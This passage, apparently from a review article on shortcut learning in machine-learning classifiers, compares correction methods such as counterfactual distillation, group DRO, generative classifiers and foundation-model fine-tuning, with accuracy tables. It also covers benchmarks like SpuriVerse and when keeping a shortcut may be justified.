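The other, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. An image generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher checks whether the correct label has changed too. If the classifier switches to "smiling" only because a watermark grew bolder, the teacher labels the altered image "not smiling." CFKD then adds that image to the training data as a counterexample to the shortcut.

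The researchers ran nine tests on five image datasets. In eight of them, the network had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight and two from each rare group. These are the averages over all nine tests when the methods that needed group labels had correct ones:

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
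| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy in six tests. But on one version of the tumour slides, it left mean accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. The altered images looked plausible, and the researchers could not find the cause.

CFKD had one advantage in this comparison: its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on a balanced version of the data. CFKD therefore indirectly used information that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender had both previously worked on CFKD.

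Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had no unseen data. In most tests it reused 32 training images, which the network usually already classified perfectly, so the loss was almost zero and retraining had little to learn from. When it used 372 images of ovarian follicles, of which the network initially classified 81.6 percent correctly, mean test accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.7 percent.

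Choosing the best settings was also difficult. With two validation images from a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A classifier that is right on half of such images has a 25 percent chance of getting both right, and among 20 such independent classifiers, at least one almost certainly will. As a developer tries more settings, the best validation score therefore increasingly reflects luck.

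Validation scores in the study were consistently higher than test scores, and selecting settings by validation score sometimes picked the wrong ones. On the follicles, the projection with the best validation score reached 76.6 percent on the test set, whereas computing the direction differently would have given 81.1 percent.

SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps, produced group labels good enough to use in only five tests, and the results were usually worse. With these labels, RR-ClArC's mean accuracy on the follicles was 68.8 percent, lower than with no correction.

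### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Each of those datasets had one intended shortcut, but real data often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset with two. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car each matched the type of car 95 percent of the time.

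The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, compared with images like the training data, when one or both cues were unusual:

| Group labels cover | Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| background | group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| background | last-layer retraining | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
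| object | group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| object | last-layer retraining | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| both | group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Methods with labels for only one shortcut reduced reliance on it but increased reliance on the other. After the developer balances the backgrounds, for example, the object still matches the label 95 percent of the time, so it is the best remaining shortcut. The correction still helped when both cues were unusual, because accuracy dropped less in every case. But a developer who measured only the labelled shortcut would have missed the increased reliance on the other.

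Labels for both shortcuts helped much more, but accuracy on familiar images dropped. Group DRO's fell from 97.6 to 91.6 percent. Cutting all eight groups to the size of the smallest lowered it to 71.1 percent, because only 1 percent of the training images remained.

Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, treats the examples the network gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and gives those examples more weight in a second training run. When the first run lasted one pass through the data, the method reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object. When it lasted two passes, the method had the opposite effect, because the network had learned the background first and the object later.

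The researchers' own method reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It makes copies of the images with one cue altered, trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and combines their predictions. The developer must know which cues to alter but does not need to label them in each image. A similar trade-off can occur within a single cue. For example, training guard models on paraphrases made their labels more stable for some responses and less stable for others.

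### Classifiers that model the whole input

Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the reverse, p(x | y), which is how likely the input would be if the label were y. It then chooses the label with the highest

p(x | y) × p(y).

Suppose a photograph shows a cow on a beach, and the classes "cow" and "camel" are equally common. A cow-shaped animal has a probability of 0.5 under "cow" and 0.001 under "camel", while sand has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4. If shape and background are independent within each class, the products are 0.01 for "cow" and 0.0004 for "camel". The sand favours "camel", but the shape is a far more consistent clue and outweighs it. (The numbers are invented.)

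Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea with modern networks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture of a given class. To classify a picture, they added noise and chose the class for which the model removed it best. For text, they trained a language model to predict a comment from a class marker placed before it, and chose the class that made the whole comment most likely.

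Once a shortcut gives the right label, an ordinary classifier has little left to learn from an example, but a generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the input, including the core feature. Measurements during training fit this explanation, since the training signal from typical examples soon faded in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

In the table, "shifted" means the worst group or, for tumour slides, a new hospital. For satellite images, it means the worst region in later years:

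| Data | Ordinary, familiar | Generative, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tumour slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

Neither the generative classifiers nor the methods they were compared with used information about the shortcuts. Given true group labels, an ordinary network can do at least as well as the generative classifiers on Waterbirds. Kumar's balanced network reached 85.8 percent accuracy in the worst group, though the networks in the two experiments were trained differently.

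Network size does not explain the results. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. In a test on comments where both networks were the same size, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for the ordinary classifier.

The loss of more than ten points on familiar comments is a serious drawback. In a simplified model, the researchers also found that a generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data when the core feature was noisy. Classifying with a diffusion model still takes too much computation for most practical uses, because the model has to process each picture many times for every possible label.

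### Improving a model that others build on

Another option is to correct the shared model before anyone trains a classifier on it. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, did this with ten of the models that turn pieces of microscope slides into embeddings. Their average robustness index on the PathoROB benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87. (PathoROB uses a different scale from the index described earlier.)

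The effect on Phikon-v2 was especially clear. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings of lymph-node tissue formed clusters that partly matched the medical centre but not whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched whether cancer was present and no longer matched the centre. The fine-tuning used no data from any of the five centres, so the improvement extended to new laboratories.

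The models' average score on a set of slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6 percent, and all ten improved. The paper's headline figure, a 43 percent gain in performance, comes from the models' rankings and makes the improvement sound much larger. Some models remained weak; the older Phikon, for example, reached an index of only 0.63. Filiot and colleagues work at Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models.

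For probes that detect malicious prompts, an easier way to change the embeddings is to append a request to classify the prompt. David and Fomin found that this raised average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. To find out why, they compared it with other added text. For Llama, adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean or an instruction to read carefully did not help on average. For Gemma, any added text helped somewhat, but a request to classify usually helped more.

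The gains were largest where the probe had done badly. With Llama, AUC rose from about 0.80 to 0.90 on one dataset and from 0.81 to 0.91 on HarmBench. Gemma's activations also became more consistent across datasets, and the AUC of a probe trained on some sources and tested on another rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

But some large losses don't show in the averages. The instruction to read carefully helped Llama's probe on two datasets but lowered its AUC on Mosscap from 83 to 63 percent. A developer should therefore test the exact wording on each kind of attack. Even the best average gain is smaller than the 8 to 16.5 points that Fomin's earlier probes lost on unseen datasets.

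### Have large models outgrown the problem?

Large pre-trained models learn from far more varied data than a typical classifier, but that data can contain shortcuts too. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese. Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to ordinary test images, which reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. CLIP models, trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more, lost only 4 to 5 points. They still recognised cartons more often when the watermark was present, and at least one of their training datasets contained watermarked cartons.

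*Escaping the SpuriVerse* by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers looked for mistakes that a misleading cue could explain, such as saying that a person with ski poles was skiing when they were walking. The researchers generated images with and without each cue, and kept 124 cues that lowered at least one of three models' accuracy by 30 points or more.

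On the original 124 questions, all 15 models scored below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. The best scored 37.9 percent, though the same models scored 64 to 85 percent on ordinary questions. These results exaggerate the problem because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test. On those with the misleading cue, o3 scored 50.0 percent, compared with 85.5 percent on ordinary questions. The benchmark shows that these failures exist but not that they are common, since reviewers attributed only 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors to misleading cues.

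Training a Llama model on generated images with misleading cues raised its accuracy on cues it had not seen from 41.6 to 80.0 percent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4 to 56.8 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had needed shortcuts for some of its correct answers. It may also have learned a new shortcut, since the answer the scene most strongly suggested was always wrong in these images. Adding ordinary questions to the training set gave 71.2 percent accuracy on unseen cues and 64.7 percent on ordinary questions.

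The models in SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. Research from 2026 still finds the problem in some types of model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text and found that size alone does not solve the problem. The largest had 3.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that larger models that answer questions may still report an absent object because its usual background is present.

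A classifier trained on top of a pre-trained model can learn its own shortcuts, as the probes that Wang and colleagues studied did. This could happen even if the pre-trained model had none.

### When a shortcut is worth keeping

Removing a shortcut often lowers accuracy, so a developer may reasonably want to keep one that will stay reliable. In Li's two-feature model, the shortcut rule is 90 percent accurate on familiar data and 35 percent accurate on data where the shortcut reverses. If the shortcut reverses in a fraction p of future inputs, the rule's overall accuracy is 90 − 55p percent, which is higher than the core rule's 77.5 percent when p is below about 23 percent.

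To rely on this argument, the developer needs labelled examples from each place the classifier will run, to measure how well the shortcut predicts the label there. Knowing that the cue is still common there is not enough. The developer also needs to know what produces the cue and to learn of any change, such as a new scanner, before relying on further predictions.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences in error rates between groups. At p = 10 percent, the shortcut rule is right 84.5 percent of the time overall but wrong 65 percent of the time for people in places where the shortcut reverses. Even if chest drains remain a reliable sign of a collapsed lung for years, a classifier that depends on them will keep missing untreated patients.

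Finally, the cue has to be available when the prediction is needed, unlike the doctors' orders that came too late for an early warning of sepsis.
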